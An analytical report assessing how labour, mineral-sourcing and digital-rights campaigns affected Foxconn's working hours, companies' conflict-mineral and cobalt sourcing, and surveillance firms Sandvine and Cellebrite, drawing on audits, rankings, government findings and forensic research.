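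Whether these workers were better off depends on their pay. SACOM found in May 2012 that take-home pay had fallen along with overtime, and that managers expected the same output in fewer hours. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, accepted that wages later rose somewhat, but said in *Broken Promises and Continuing Worker Abuses* that the increases largely coincided with rises in the legal minimum wage. Nobody seems to have compared Foxconn's wages with those at factories that campaigners had ignored, as Harrison and Scorse did for Indonesian factories, so the effect on workers' incomes is unknown.

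### A score of 98 per cent

In August 2012, after its first check, the FLA announced that Foxconn had finished all 195 items then due and 89 others early, according to iClarified's *Fair Labor Association Status Report Finds Progress at Foxconn* (2012). The FLA counted 354 of the plan's 360 items (98.3 per cent) as complete at its second check and 356 (98.9 per cent) at its third. The four remaining items all concerned working hours.

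The FLA's president, Auret van Heerden, defended a gradual approach. The FLA's plan set 60 hours as the first target and gave Foxconn until July 2013 to reach the legal limit, because Foxconn needed time to recruit workers and build dormitories. When Foxconn missed the legal limit, van Heerden still called its compliance with the 60-hour standard "a significant step in the right direction", as quoted in CDRinfo's *Fair Labor Association Says Progress Has Been Made at Apple Supplier Foxconn* (2013). His defence has some merit, since getting almost every worker under 60 hours was a real change and the FLA openly reported that the factories were still breaking the law.

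The Economic Policy Institute objected to the score on several grounds. The FLA gave every item equal weight, so a minor improvement counted for as much as obeying the law on working hours. It also gave full marks for partial fixes. At Longhua, for example, it approved a plan to raise the number of workers on a 32-member union committee from two to at least three. The new overtime rule also earned full marks, although a worker who regularly stayed 25 minutes late would still lose about 50 hours' pay a year. Some of the most expensive promises, such as protecting pay, did not affect the score.

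The two sides also disagreed about back pay. The FLA argued that Foxconn had kept no records of the time workers spent in unpaid meetings, so nobody could calculate what it owed. It also said its auditors had found no individual workers who lost money under the 30-minute rule. Nova and Shapiro replied that investigators could estimate the hours from workers' testimony, and that the FLA was letting Foxconn benefit from its own failure to keep records. They also noted that Apple and Foxconn had promised to find the affected workers themselves.

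Nova ran another monitoring group, the Worker Rights Consortium, and was hardly a neutral judge. But the institute's case against the score is convincing because it rests mostly on the FLA's own figures and on promises the FLA had announced. More than half the workforce was still working illegal hours, which a reader would not guess from the 98.9 per cent score alone.

### Conditions after 2013

The FLA inspected three factories with about 178,000 workers, fewer than a fifth of the million or more in Apple's supply chain. It had said that Foxconn would apply the reforms at all its Chinese sites. But in September 2012 SACOM investigated Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant, which the FLA had not inspected, and found that workers on some iPhone production lines did up to 100 hours of overtime a month. Workers there were making the iPhone 5, which SumOfUs had wanted Apple to make ethically.

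China Labor Watch, a New York advocacy group that sends undercover investigators into factories, has since investigated the Zhengzhou plant repeatedly. In 2019 it reported that agency workers made up about half the workforce, though the legal maximum was 10 per cent. Agency workers are contracted through an outside firm and usually receive fewer benefits. Apple and Foxconn confirmed that the plant used too many of them and promised to fix this (Gurman 2019, *Apple Admits Breaking Chinese Labor Laws in the World's Largest iPhone Factory*). Apple called most of the other allegations false.

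Six years later, little had changed. China Labor Watch's *Apple's Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025) estimates that agency workers still made up more than half of the plant's 150,000 to 200,000 workers, five times the legal cap. Most people worked 60 hours a week in the peak season, and some worked 75. Foxconn paid some agency workers 12 yuan of their hourly wage each month and held back the other 13 yuan until the end of the following month. Those who resigned too early lost the held-back pay.

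The investigators did find some improvements. They found no underage workers, and peak-season overtime was slightly lower than in 2019 until August, when it returned to the earlier level. They interviewed only 102 workers, so their plant-wide figures are estimates, though their figure for agency workers is close to the one behind the breach both companies admitted in 2019. Zhengzhou was not one of the FLA's three factories, so these findings can't show whether the shorter hours at Longhua and Guanlan lasted.

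Apple replied that it regularly commissions third-party audits, and that its teams were on site and had begun an immediate investigation. Foxconn did not immediately comment (Welch, 2025, *Foxconn Workers Faced Tough Conditions During Rush to Make iPhone 17*). In August 2026 the Zhengzhou plant was again recruiting urgently for the new iPhones and offering a 7,800 yuan bonus to workers who stayed three months (Global Times, 2026, *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China*).

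### Why company-funded audits favour easy fixes

Apple commissioned the inspections and was a major contributor to the FLA. Its funding could have affected the result even if the auditors were honest. An auditor working for a buyer looks for faults at the supplier's factory, but some causes of overtime lie with the buyer. Apple decides how many phones it wants, by when and at what price. The FLA advised Apple to help resolve the causes of excessive overtime but did not specify what Apple should change about its prices, volumes or deadlines, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Analysis of Fair Labor Association (FLA) investigative report on labour practices* (2012).

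Higher hourly pay is the hardest item for the factory to deliver on its own. China Labor Watch puts profit margins in this business at around 3 per cent, so Foxconn has little room to raise wages unless Apple pays more. Apple could have afforded to do so, as it made $47 billion in profit over the five quarters that the action plan covered.

The Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour-rights group, noticed another bias. The auditors nearly always identified the root cause of a violation as a missing policy or a lack of awareness. Writing a missing policy is cheap and easy to verify, but it may not change what happens in the factory. Foxconn added the overtime limit to its rules and posted it on notice boards, but kept exceeding it. The plan also included items with verbs such as "review", "enhance" and "encourage", which a company can complete without changing much.

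Paperwork can mislead auditors in other ways. At Zhengzhou in 2025, new workers had one day of training and then signed attendance sheets for two more days that never took place, so the files would show an auditor three days of training for each worker. The timing of a visit can also affect what auditors find. The FLA's assessors made their first return visit in June and July 2012, before iPhone 5 production peaked, when shorter hours were easier to keep to.

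The great advantage of company-funded audits is access. Foxconn let the FLA survey 35,000 workers and examine its records, while SACOM and China Labor Watch have had to rely on interviews and undercover jobs. Most of the figures critics used against Apple came from the FLA. The FLA's data were more useful than its score, and an audit that reported take-home pay and peak-season hours every year would have been harder for Apple to present as a success.

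Workers had little say in what the auditors measured. GoodElectronics complained that the FLA's board had no trade unionists and no campaign groups with critical expertise in electronics. When SACOM interviewed Foxconn workers shortly after the FLA published its plan, the great majority knew nothing about it.

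## Did campaigns over Congolese minerals change companies or mines?

Apple could send inspectors into Foxconn's factories because Foxconn was its direct supplier. Mines are much harder to reach. About six steps separate a mine from a mobile phone, and 10 to 15 companies may be involved, according to the Enough Project's *Getting to Conflict-Free* (2010). Two campaigns have nevertheless tried to make technology companies take responsibility for mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first, from about 2008, concerned tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the east of the country. Armed groups made money from many of the mines, so campaigners called these four "conflict minerals". The second began in 2016 and concerned cobalt, a battery metal that children and adults dig by hand in the south.

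### How the rankings worked

The Enough Project, a Washington group founded in 2007 to campaign against genocide, led the first campaign. It had no mass membership, and ordinary supporters took part mainly through a student network, described in the Enough Project's *Conflict-Free Campus Initiative*. Students put pressure on companies indirectly by asking universities, which buy many computers, to favour companies that sourced minerals responsibly from Congo. By the Enough Project's count, students from more than 175 schools joined and 19 institutions passed resolutions. Stanford acted first, adopting guidelines in 2010 on how to vote its shares, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Naming and shaming' may not be enough to halt conflict mining*.

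The Enough Project's other tactic was to rank companies. It wrote to 21 large electronics firms around the end of 2008 and published their first scores in December 2010. It asked 18 questions about tracing suppliers, auditing them, certifying mines, meeting campaigners and supporting legislation. For example, a company earned one point for each metal whose smelters (the plants that turn ore into metal) it publicly identified, and up to four for lobbying Congress in favour of a law. HP scored highest, with 32 per cent.

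Such a questionnaire turns a general demand for clean minerals into a list of tasks, each with a known reward. In 2010 one firm replied that auditing deep into the supply chain was "practically impossible", although its competitors were already auditing tantalum smelters. Publishing the firms' scores together made that excuse hard to defend. Callaway's *Demand the Supply* (2017) also scored companies that did not reply, using their public statements, and Neiman Marcus, a retailer that ignored the survey, got zero.

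The 2017 ranking also shows how campaigners can use draft scores to press companies for changes before publication. Companies saw their scores in July and had until November to improve them. When the Enough Project first contacted Google early that year, the company did not belong to a forum on responsible gold mining. By the end of August it had joined, and it finished second in the ranking. The change was specific and quick, which is good evidence that the ranking had some effect, but joining a forum requires little from a company like Google.

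Several scores rose sharply between the first two rankings, as Lezhnev and Hellmuth (2012), in *Taking Conflict Out of Consumer Gadgets*, reported.

| Company | 2010 | 2012 | 2017 (new scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 24% | 60% | Between 72.5 and 76 points out of 120 |
| HP | 32% | 54% | Between 72.5 and 76 points out of 120 |
| Philips | 11% | 48% | Not ranked |
| Apple | 13% | 38% | 114 points out of 120 |

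Part of the rise came from a change in the questions. The 2010 questionnaire had 55 points, eight of them for tracing all four metals back to the mine. The 2012 version dropped that question and had 48 points. HP probably earned nothing on it in 2010, in which case removing it would have lifted HP's score that year from 32 to about 37 per cent. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but the dropped question was one of those most directly about the mines. Nintendo came last in both years and apparently did nothing.

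### Was it the ranking or the law?

In July 2010, five months before the first ranking, Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to disclose whether their products need any of the four minerals. If the minerals may have come from Congo or its neighbours, the company must investigate their source. The SEC issued its detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports under it in 2014.

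Lezhnev and Hellmuth credited both the law and consumer activism for the companies' progress. Companies of all kinds told them that the law had sped up their work. As evidence for activism, they noted that the law also covered carmakers, jewellers and aerospace firms, but none of these industries had gone as far as electronics, the activists' main target. The comparison is useful, but the Enough Project was assessing its own campaign, and electronics firms had also started earlier and had an industry association that was already auditing smelters.

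The cobalt campaign provides better evidence of the law's effect, because section 1502 does not cover cobalt. Amnesty International's *Time to Recharge* (2017) examined 28 companies that might be using Congolese cobalt. Most already had policies on the four conflict minerals, but only a quarter had a policy that named cobalt and followed the accepted international standard, up from none in 2016. The comparison covers the same companies and the same country, although the conflict-minerals campaign had started several years earlier. The gap suggests that the law was the main reason written policies became common, while the rankings probably mattered more in pushing a few leading firms beyond what the law required.

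Either campaign could have a narrow effect on a company. In November 2017, for example, Microsoft was in the top five of the Enough Project's ranking, but Amnesty International gave it the lowest possible rating on cobalt.

Campaigners also helped to pass and defend the law, which makes the two effects harder to separate. Motorola and RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, lobbied for the bill. When the US Chamber of Commerce threatened to sue over the SEC's rule, activists asked companies to object, and Microsoft, GE, Panasonic and Motorola Solutions did. In 2017 the SEC's acting chair called the rule "misguided" and invited comments. Nearly 12,000 arrived, according to Callaway, 99 per cent of them in favour of keeping the rule, a response that a small expert group could not have produced.

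The rule survived but became weaker. An appeals court had already ruled that forcing companies to declare that their products were "not found to be" conflict-free violated their right to free speech. In April 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that did not describe their investigations.

### Intel's conflict-free processors

The campaign's best-known success came in January 2014, when Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced that every microprocessor the company shipped that year would use conflict-free minerals. ITSCI, a scheme that tags sacks of ore at the mine, reported in *starting now all intel microprocessors are conflict free* (2014) that Krzanich had first thought of leaving Congo altogether but decided that this would deprive thousands of people of a living. By the end of the year Intel's staff had visited 88 smelters in 21 countries,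 and 97 smelters in its supply chain had passed an audit, according to Intel (2014).

The promise covered processors only. Sustainable Brands' *Intel to Validate Broader Product Base as Conflict-Free in 2016* reported that Intel planned to extend it to its wider product range that year. "Conflict-free" also means only that the minerals did not fund armed groups, so a conflict-free mine can still be dangerous or pay its workers badly.

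According to *Looking Inside*, a Stanford business-school case study (Shotts and Melvin, 2015), Intel began working on the problem in 2008 and surveyed its suppliers in 2009. Neither the law nor the ranking can explain why Intel started. The Enough Project sent its first letters at about the same time, so it is unclear whether Intel acted before or after hearing from campaigners. The form of Intel's promise is easier to trace to the campaign. The 2010 questionnaire offered four points for making one product verifiably conflict-free all the way back to the mine, and by 2012 Intel had publicly committed to making such a product by 2013.

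Intel also helped lead the electronics industry's programme for auditing smelters, which other manufacturers then used. At the start of 2012, 11 smelters and refiners worldwide had passed audits for the four minerals. By November 2017, 250 out of 322 had, Callaway reported. This industry-wide change in practice went further than most of the concessions on Foxconn's working hours.

### What happened at the mines

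The law was meant to reduce violence by cutting off armed groups' money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether it did in *Conflict Minerals* (2024), using data on violent events in eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. GAO compared territories that the rule was likely to affect strongly with territories that it was likely to affect less. If the rule had worked, violence should have fallen in the first group relative to the second. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between territories, events that affected the whole region in a given month, mineral prices, rainfall, and earlier or nearby violence.

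GAO found no such fall in how often violence occurred or in the number of violent events. It also found that violence had spread in territories with small-scale gold mines, but not in those with tin, tantalum or tungsten mines. Gold is valuable in small amounts and easy to smuggle and melt down. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule does not cover. Armed groups that lost income from the other minerals therefore had a reason to fight over gold.

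The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results. The method would miss any benefit that reached every territory equally. Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to end a conflict that involves neighbouring governments, ethnic tensions and a weak state.

Companies' reporting improved. In 2023 an estimated 63 per cent of companies that filed reports reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from, up from 49 per cent in 2015. But of those that investigated further, 62 per cent could not determine the source. The estimates come from a random sample of 100 filings.

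Academic studies that GAO reviewed suggest that the law did harm. A 2023 study found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo up to 2016 and reduced employment at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Its author suggests that miners without work had more reason to join armed groups. Another study, covering the years before 2013, found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians, perhaps to replace lost income.

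The law was not the only cause of miners' lost income. In 2010 Congo's president banned all mining and mineral exports in the east, and some companies voluntarily stopped buying Congolese minerals. Both cut miners' incomes while the law was new, and their effects may be hard to separate from the law's in studies of those years. But the harm was foreseeable. In its first ranking the Enough Project warned that if tens of thousands of miners lost their livelihoods, more of them might join armed groups. Callaway later accepted that Congress should have provided support for miners from the start. In 2017 only five of the 20 ranked companies earned credit for funding projects in mining communities. Together those five gave more than $500,000 in a year, while the 20 companies had a combined market value of more than $3 trillion.

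Conditions improved at some mines, but the gains did not last everywhere. UN investigators reported in 2017 that tracing schemes had considerably reduced the direct income armed groups drew from tin, tantalum and tungsten. Households near traced mines also reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, according to a 2020 study that GAO cites. By December 2023, however, the UN investigators found that checks on these three minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups widely interfered with mining.

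### Cobalt

In January 2016 Amnesty International and the Congolese group Afrewatch published *This Is What We Die For*, the first full account of how cobalt dug by hand reaches well-known brands. Researchers visited five mining sites and interviewed nearly 90 current and former miners, 17 of them children. Children as young as seven collected ore, and many earned one or two dollars a day. A UN-run radio station had reported accidents that killed more than 80 miners in 15 months, and the true number was probably much higher.

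The researchers followed ore from the mines to a market where traders bought it without asking who had dug it. Many of these traders sold to a subsidiary of Huayou Cobalt, a large Chinese refiner. The researchers used investor documents and company websites to connect Huayou to battery makers, and battery makers to firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung. Amnesty wrote to the companies, and none said it had contacted Huayou before receiving the letter.

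In 2017 Apple became the first company to publish the names of its cobalt refiners. Amnesty's campaign had asked companies to identify the refiners that handled their cobalt, so the timing and form of Apple's disclosure suggest that the campaign was an important cause. Apple also had an advantage over most firms because it had already traced its smelters for the conflict minerals.

That November Amnesty International ranked 28 companies on five questions, covering their links to Huayou, policies, tracing, disclosure and action to reduce or repair harm. Each answer scored 0, 1, 3 or 6, and Amnesty converted the total into bars on a battery icon. Apple and the battery maker Samsung SDI got three bars out of four. Microsoft, Huawei, Lenovo and ZTE were the lowest-rated consumer electronics firms, with no bars. No company earned full marks for reducing or repairing harm.

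Huayou changed more than many of its customers. It mapped its suppliers and began a programme against child labour, but kept buying ore dug by hand so that families would not lose their income. It did not disclose which mines it had used or what it had found there. When Afrewatch returned to three mining areas in March 2017, adults and children were still working in unsafe conditions.

Amnesty next targeted carmakers. None of the seven it ranked in 2017 named its cobalt refiners. When it published its 2024 scorecards, Amnesty said that BYD named no smelters, refiners or mines, and that neither Hyundai nor Mitsubishi had shown that it had traced its battery metals to particular mines. BYD, which did not reply to Amnesty's request for information in 2017, was among the worst performers that year and came last in 2024. A ranking aimed mainly at Western customers and investors may have little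 effect on a company that depends on them less.

### Why companies publish lists

In both campaigns, companies responded most readily by producing documents, first written policies and then lists of smelters or refiners. By 2017, 19 of the 20 companies in the Enough Project's ranking had a public policy on conflict minerals.

Publishing a list of suppliers suits both companies and campaigners. It does a company little harm: the Enough Project noted that HP published its suppliers, including one smelter, without losing ground to competitors. Campaigners can check and score a list without visiting Congo. A list of refiners is also manageable because the supply chain narrows at that point. In 2010 about a dozen smelters processed roughly 80 per cent of the world's tantalum. To go further, companies would have to trace ore through many traders to reach the mines, and pay for safety equipment,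 schools or better wages to improve them.

However, readers can learn almost nothing about working conditions from a refiner's name, because ore from safe and dangerous mines can be mixed before it reaches the refiner, as it was at the cobalt market Amnesty visited. Two companies with identical refiner lists could therefore be using metal from very different mines. Like the later carmaker scorecards, Amnesty's 2017 scores did not measure whether companies' policies worked.

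More useful evidence exists, but companies use it less. ITSCI, a tracing scheme, recorded 916 incidents in 2016 and had resolved 324 of them by the end of the year. Of the 20 companies Callaway ranked, only Apple and HP said they followed up incidents with tracing schemes. Amnesty International asked companies to publish their assessments of how well each refiner checked its suppliers, and in 2017 it judged that no company met the international standard.

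Published supplier lists still help later campaigns. Amnesty's researchers had to piece together the links between Huayou and the brands from scattered documents. A published list gives investigators that part of the supply chain, and a company that has named a refiner can no longer deny the connection.

### Lawsuits and export bans

Campaigners have also used lawsuits. In 2019 families of children killed or injured in cobalt mines sued Apple, Google, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla in the United States. An appeals court ruled for the companies in March 2024, reasoning that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the mines' operators. For now, the ruling leaves campaigners with little legal pressure to use alongside a ranking.

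In December 2024 the Congolese government filed criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium over conflict minerals. Apple disputed the claims and said it had already told its suppliers to stop buying the four minerals from Congo and Rwanda. Apple had topped the 2017 ranking partly because it bought clean minerals from Congo, but it had since decided that it could no longer do so safely.

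The biggest recent changes in the cobalt trade have come from the Congolese government. It replaced an export ban with quotas that capped exports at 96,600 tonnes (Ncube, *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*, 2026). It also reassigned unused quotas to a state-controlled body (Reuters, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026) and banned the export of cobalt concentrate to force companies to process it in Congo (Reuters, *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says*, 2026). Shanghai Metals Market calculated that exports in the first half of 2026 were 59 per cent below their 2024 peak (*DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers*, 2026).

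On 30 November 2026 the government suspended cobalt exports again, with no end date. It cited falling prices, weaker demand and growing stocks, according to Voltgrid News' *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply* (2026). None of these reasons concerns miners' safety or child labour. The 2010 mining ban in the east cost many small-scale miners their income, and a long suspension could do the same to those who dig cobalt in the south.

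## What made surveillance firms stop selling to abusive governments?

Apple and the carmakers sell to the public, so campaigners can threaten their reputation with buyers. Firms that sell surveillance equipment to governments and network operators have no consumers to boycott, but campaigners have still tried to make three of them drop abusive clients. Sandvine, founded in Canada, makes equipment that inspects and filters internet traffic. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces tools for copying the contents of phones. NSO Group, also Israeli, makes Pegasus, spyware that infects phones remotely. Unlike the large technology companies whose staff have protested against government contracts, these are little-known specialists. Sandvine conceded the most, after the US government restricted its access to American suppliers.

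### Tracing a tool to its maker

Governments rarely admit to buying such tools, so campaigners first have to prove that a company's product was involved. Forensic researchers look for technical traces that the product leaves. In Egypt, a technology and law group called Masaar tested 20 blocked websites over the network of the state-controlled phone company and concluded that Sandvine equipment was blocking 15 of them (*Press and Human Rights Websites Blocked in Egypt Using Sandvine Equipment*). The data packets carried an identification number, 13330, that the Citizen Lab had previously found on a Sandvine device.

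An iPhone logs an identifier for each computer that pairs with it by cable, and the Citizen Lab found the same identifier on several iPhones that the Jordanian authorities had seized. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* attributes the identifier to Cellebrite with high confidence because it also appears in software that Cellebrite has digitally signed.

Such a trace identifies the maker but not the customer, so researchers have to infer who used the tool from who was holding the phone at the time. Citizen Lab (2026) asked Cellebrite to make its tools leave a watermark unique to each customer, which would also help the company investigate its clients. Citizen Lab had raised the idea in earlier letters but received no substantive answer.

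### Six years of criticism

Sandvine originally sold only to private companies. Bloomberg (2021) reported that Francisco Partners, a San Francisco private equity firm, bought Sandvine in 2017 and replaced its executives, and that Sandvine then began selling to governments with poor human-rights records. Francisco Partners had also invested in NSO Group (Citizen Lab, *Bad Traffic*, 2018). *Sandvine to withdraw from 56 countries following U.S. sanctions* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2024) reports that Citizen Lab exposed the use of Sandvine's equipment in Turkey and Syria, allegedly to redirect hundreds of internet users to spyware.

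In February 2018, Sandvine's chief executive responded to criticism by saying that the company already had a "comprehensive" ethics policy and an ethics committee that consulted human-rights indices. The company also threatened Citizen Lab researchers with legal action. Both details come from Access Now's *Sandvine Corporation's recent announcement of reforms* (2024), a letter signed by 18 organisations and seven experts. Access Now, which coordinated much of the advocacy on Sandvine, is a staff-run digital-rights group without a mass membership.

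Sandvine did turn against one client in this period. In September 2020 it demanded that the national internet exchange in Belarus return Sandvine's equipment, saying that someone had altered it to disrupt the internet during a disputed election (Sandvine, 2020). Sandvine opened its statement by applauding the US State Department, which had just stopped recognising Alexander Lukashenko as the country's elected leader. This was an easy concession because Washington had already turned against Lukashenko, and Sandvine kept its business in Egypt.

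In 2023 the Citizen Lab found that Sandvine equipment was used in an attempt to inject spyware into an Egyptian opposition politician's phone. According to the lab's director, Ronald Deibert, the US government put Sandvine on its Entity List after the lab published the finding (CTV News, *Waterloo, Ont. tech company blacklisted by U.S. Commerce Department*).

### How the Entity List works

The Entity List, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, names companies, research institutions and individuals to which the US restricts exports. It covers those that officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote whom to add, but removal takes a unanimous vote.

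The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024) required a licence to supply Sandvine with any item subject to US export rules from 27 February. Officials would refuse applications by default. The rule named Sandvine's offices in six countries, including Sweden, India and the United Arab Emirates, so the company could not avoid the requirement by ordering American goods through a foreign branch.

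The listing threatened Sandvine's supply of the processors, servers and software it needs to make network equipment. Many of these are American or fall under American rules even when the seller is foreign. Without them, the company would struggle to build new systems or repair old ones, which gives customers a reason to look elsewhere even though the listing did not forbid them to buy from Sandvine. The listing also damages a company's reputation with the people who finance it. Deibert said it signalled to investors and potential customers that Sandvine was on a "naughty list".

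Sandvine soon carried out mass layoffs, possibly of hundreds of employees, according to the summary of a Bloomberg report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights risks amplify financial fallout for surveillance tech firm Sandvine*. In August 2024 Francisco Partners said it no longer owned the company, which it had combined with another network-equipment maker in a $444 million deal seven years earlier (Bloomberg Law's *Francisco Partners Ends Ownership of Crisis-Plagued Sandvine* (2024)). The new owners, American investment firms that had lent Sandvine money, cut its debts and agreed to put in new capital, according to Sandvine's *New ownership group commits new financing* (2024).

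### What each pressure contributed

In September 2024 Sandvine, which now trades as AppLogic Networks, announced that it had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more. It said it would stop operating in every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, had classed as non-democratic in 2023. It also promised a new chief executive, a board committee on human rights and 1 per cent of its profits for digital-rights groups. It admitted that its response to earlier reports of misuse had been "insufficient". The US government took Sandvine off the list on 21 October, eight months after adding it.

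The Commerce Department's listing of Sandvine was almost certainly the decisive cause. For six years, published evidence without a legal penalty had led the company only to withdraw from Belarus and defend its existing policies. Once listed, Sandvine hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to help identify changes and argue its case to officials, according to the firm's *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List*. Sandvine says it drew up its commitments in consultation with the Commerce and State Departments. Every department on the committee had to agree to its removal, so the company had good reason to offer a lot. Its lenders, who had their own money to protect, replaced the board that had overseen the sales to governments.

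Published evidence from researchers and campaigners probably influenced the listing. The official grounds were that Egypt used Sandvine's technology to monitor the web, block news and target political actors and activists, which closely matched what Masaar and the Citizen Lab had documented. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) says that the organisation and other groups had given American policymakers evidence over several years and urged them to impose sanctions. Officials had other sources, including their own intelligence, so it is impossible to know whether they would have acted without the campaigners.

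Access Now welcomed the reforms but objected that the government had acted on promises in a press release. It wanted a probation period with public reports, and a return to the list if Sandvine failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) quotes an official saying that recognising a company's reform is just as critical as restricting trade. That is reasonable, since a company has little reason to concede if the penalty stays in place afterwards. But 24 of the promised exits were still to come, and the government could have waited for them. It kept some leverage, because the committee can put a company back on the list by majority vote.

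### Did Sandvine leave?

In February 2026 Access Now, Masaar and nine other groups demanded proof that AppLogic Networks had left Egypt (Access Now, *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom*, 2026). The company replied within the month (AppLogic Networks, 2026). The table compares its account with what outsiders can establish.

| Promise in September 2024 | The company's account in early 2026 | What outsiders can establish |
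|---|---|---|
| Leave 32 countries | It had already left when it made the announcement | Little, since it did not name them |
| Leave 24 more by the end of 2025 | It had left "over 20 non-democracies" | Only Egypt was named, and "over 20" may or may not mean all 24 |
| Stop serving Egypt's government by 31 March 2025 | It stopped on time and owns no hardware there | At least 630 websites remain blocked, by unknown means |
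| Give 1 per cent of profits to digital-rights groups | It made a first donation | It did not name the recipient or state the amount |
| Consult the groups affected | It offered to meet them | Access Now and the company each blame the other for cancelled meetings |

The exits are probably real. AppLogic Networks' *Putting Business Integrity into Action* (2026) announced that they were complete, and the company says Sandvine reports on them to the US government, where making a false claim would be dangerous. But those reports are not public. Access Now's *From Sandvine to AppLogic Networks* (2026) said critically that the reforms had "largely remained at the level of public statements". This seems too harsh if the company has given up its Egyptian contracts, which would be a change in practice.

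Whether Sandvine's exit has helped Egyptian readers is unclear. Campaigners pointed out that Egypt had blocked the news site Zawia3, but it did so on 20 February 2025, before the government contracts were due to end, so the block doesn't show that Sandvine equipment was still working after the exit. The company says it owns no hardware in Egypt, but a customer can own and run equipment after the supplier leaves, so it may still be working. Masaar could settle much of this by repeating its test for the number 13330. If the number no longer appears, Egypt has probably found another way to block the same sites, and the campaign will have changed the supplier without reducing censorship.

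The company has since joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a forum where companies, campaigners and academics work on human rights in technology. *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025) announced it as an observer, and AppLogic Networks lists itself as a full member from 2026. Its compliance chief argues that refusing to sell in non-democratic countries is the most effective way to prevent misuse (Tate (2026), in *AppLogic Networks responds to investor guide on high-risk technologies*). Such a rule leaves managers little room for excuses. In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Access Now said that governments can misuse technology anywhere, including in democracies. Serbia is an example, since the index that Sandvine used classed it as a flawed democracy in 2023.

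### Why Cellebrite dropped Serbia but not Jordan or Kenya

Cellebrite decides case by case whether to stop selling to a client, and has often done so after bad publicity or legal action. It cancelled its contracts in Russia and Belarus in March 2021, six months after the Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack petitioned a Tel Aviv court over its sales to Russian investigators. It announced its exit from Bangladesh the same year, after Access Now campaigned against its listing on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The listing gave campaigners an obvious way to put pressure on the company through investors. In a 2021 filing to the US financial regulator, Cellebrite acknowledged that revelations of abuse could hurt its revenue.

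The Serbian case began in February 2024, when police brought in Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, after a traffic stop and had him leave his phone at the station's reception. *A Digital Prison* (Amnesty International, 2024) recounts that he found its data and wi-fi turned off when he got it back, so he asked Amnesty's Security Lab to examine it. The lab found traces of a Cellebrite product. It also found that the Serbian authorities had used such tools to unlock phones and then install spyware on them.

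Cellebrite reviewed the allegations and announced on 25 February 2025, about two months after Amnesty's report, that it was suspending the relevant customers' use of its products (Amnesty International's *Serbia*, 2025). It would not say whether the suspension was permanent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer over alleged use of its technology*. Cellebrite named Amnesty's report as the reason for its review, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a campaign group causing a company to act.

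The Citizen Lab's findings on Jordan, published in January 2026, covered seven cases. Four were based on traces in activists' phones and three on court records. Cellebrite replied that its policy was not to comment on specifics, and it would not say whether its ethics committee would investigate.

In February the laboratory reported traces of Cellebrite's technology on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, a Kenyan activist who plans to run for president. Police had arrested him in July 2025, and when he got the phone back in September its password protection was gone. This time Cellebrite said that it investigates thoroughly when people present "credible, substantiated evidence" directly to its team, according to The Record's news report *Citizen Lab*. It did not commit to an investigation in Kenya.

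Weak evidence can't explain the difference. Jordan's evidence was in one respect the strongest of the three, because police technical reports filed in court named Cellebrite's products and so identified both the customer and the maker. The Kenyan evidence was thinner. It concerned a single phone, and although the phone was in police custody, the trace did not show which agency had used the tool.

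How the police used the tools is a better explanation. Cellebrite says it sells them for "legally sanctioned investigations" under a warrant or local equivalent. Planting spyware on a journalist's phone plainly falls outside that description. In Jordan, police were mostly collecting evidence for prosecutions under the country's Cybercrime Law, which punishes vaguely defined offences such as stirring up "sedition". Cellebrite could regard that as lawful use. The Citizen Lab objects that using the tools to prosecute peaceful critics breaches human-rights treaties Jordan has ratified, whatever its domestic law allows. The searches were also excessive by the standards of an ordinary investigation. In one case, police needed only to show that a phone was logged in to a particular Facebook account, but they set out to extract the phone's data in bulk.

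Cellebrite has never given this explanation, and other motives are possible. Jordan and Kenya may be more valuable clients, or Cellebrite may still be reviewing them in private. A private review has become less likely with time. In its report on Russia in the summer of 2026, the Citizen Lab still saw no sign that Cellebrite had cancelled either country's contracts.

That report, Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite*, also shows that cancelling a contract may change little. Russian authorities used Cellebrite's tools on the phone of the opposition activist Andrey Pivovarov around 17 June 2021, three months after the company had cancelled its Russian contracts. The cancellation stopped updates, but the equipment could still work offline. Police searched the phone for the names of his associates, and hackers linked to Russian intelligence later targeted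 one of them abroad. Cellebrite says that any use in Russia after March 2021 was unauthorised and that its old equipment does not work on modern phones. It is moving its customers to subscriptions, under which a device should stop working when its licence expires. That would make future cancellations more effective.

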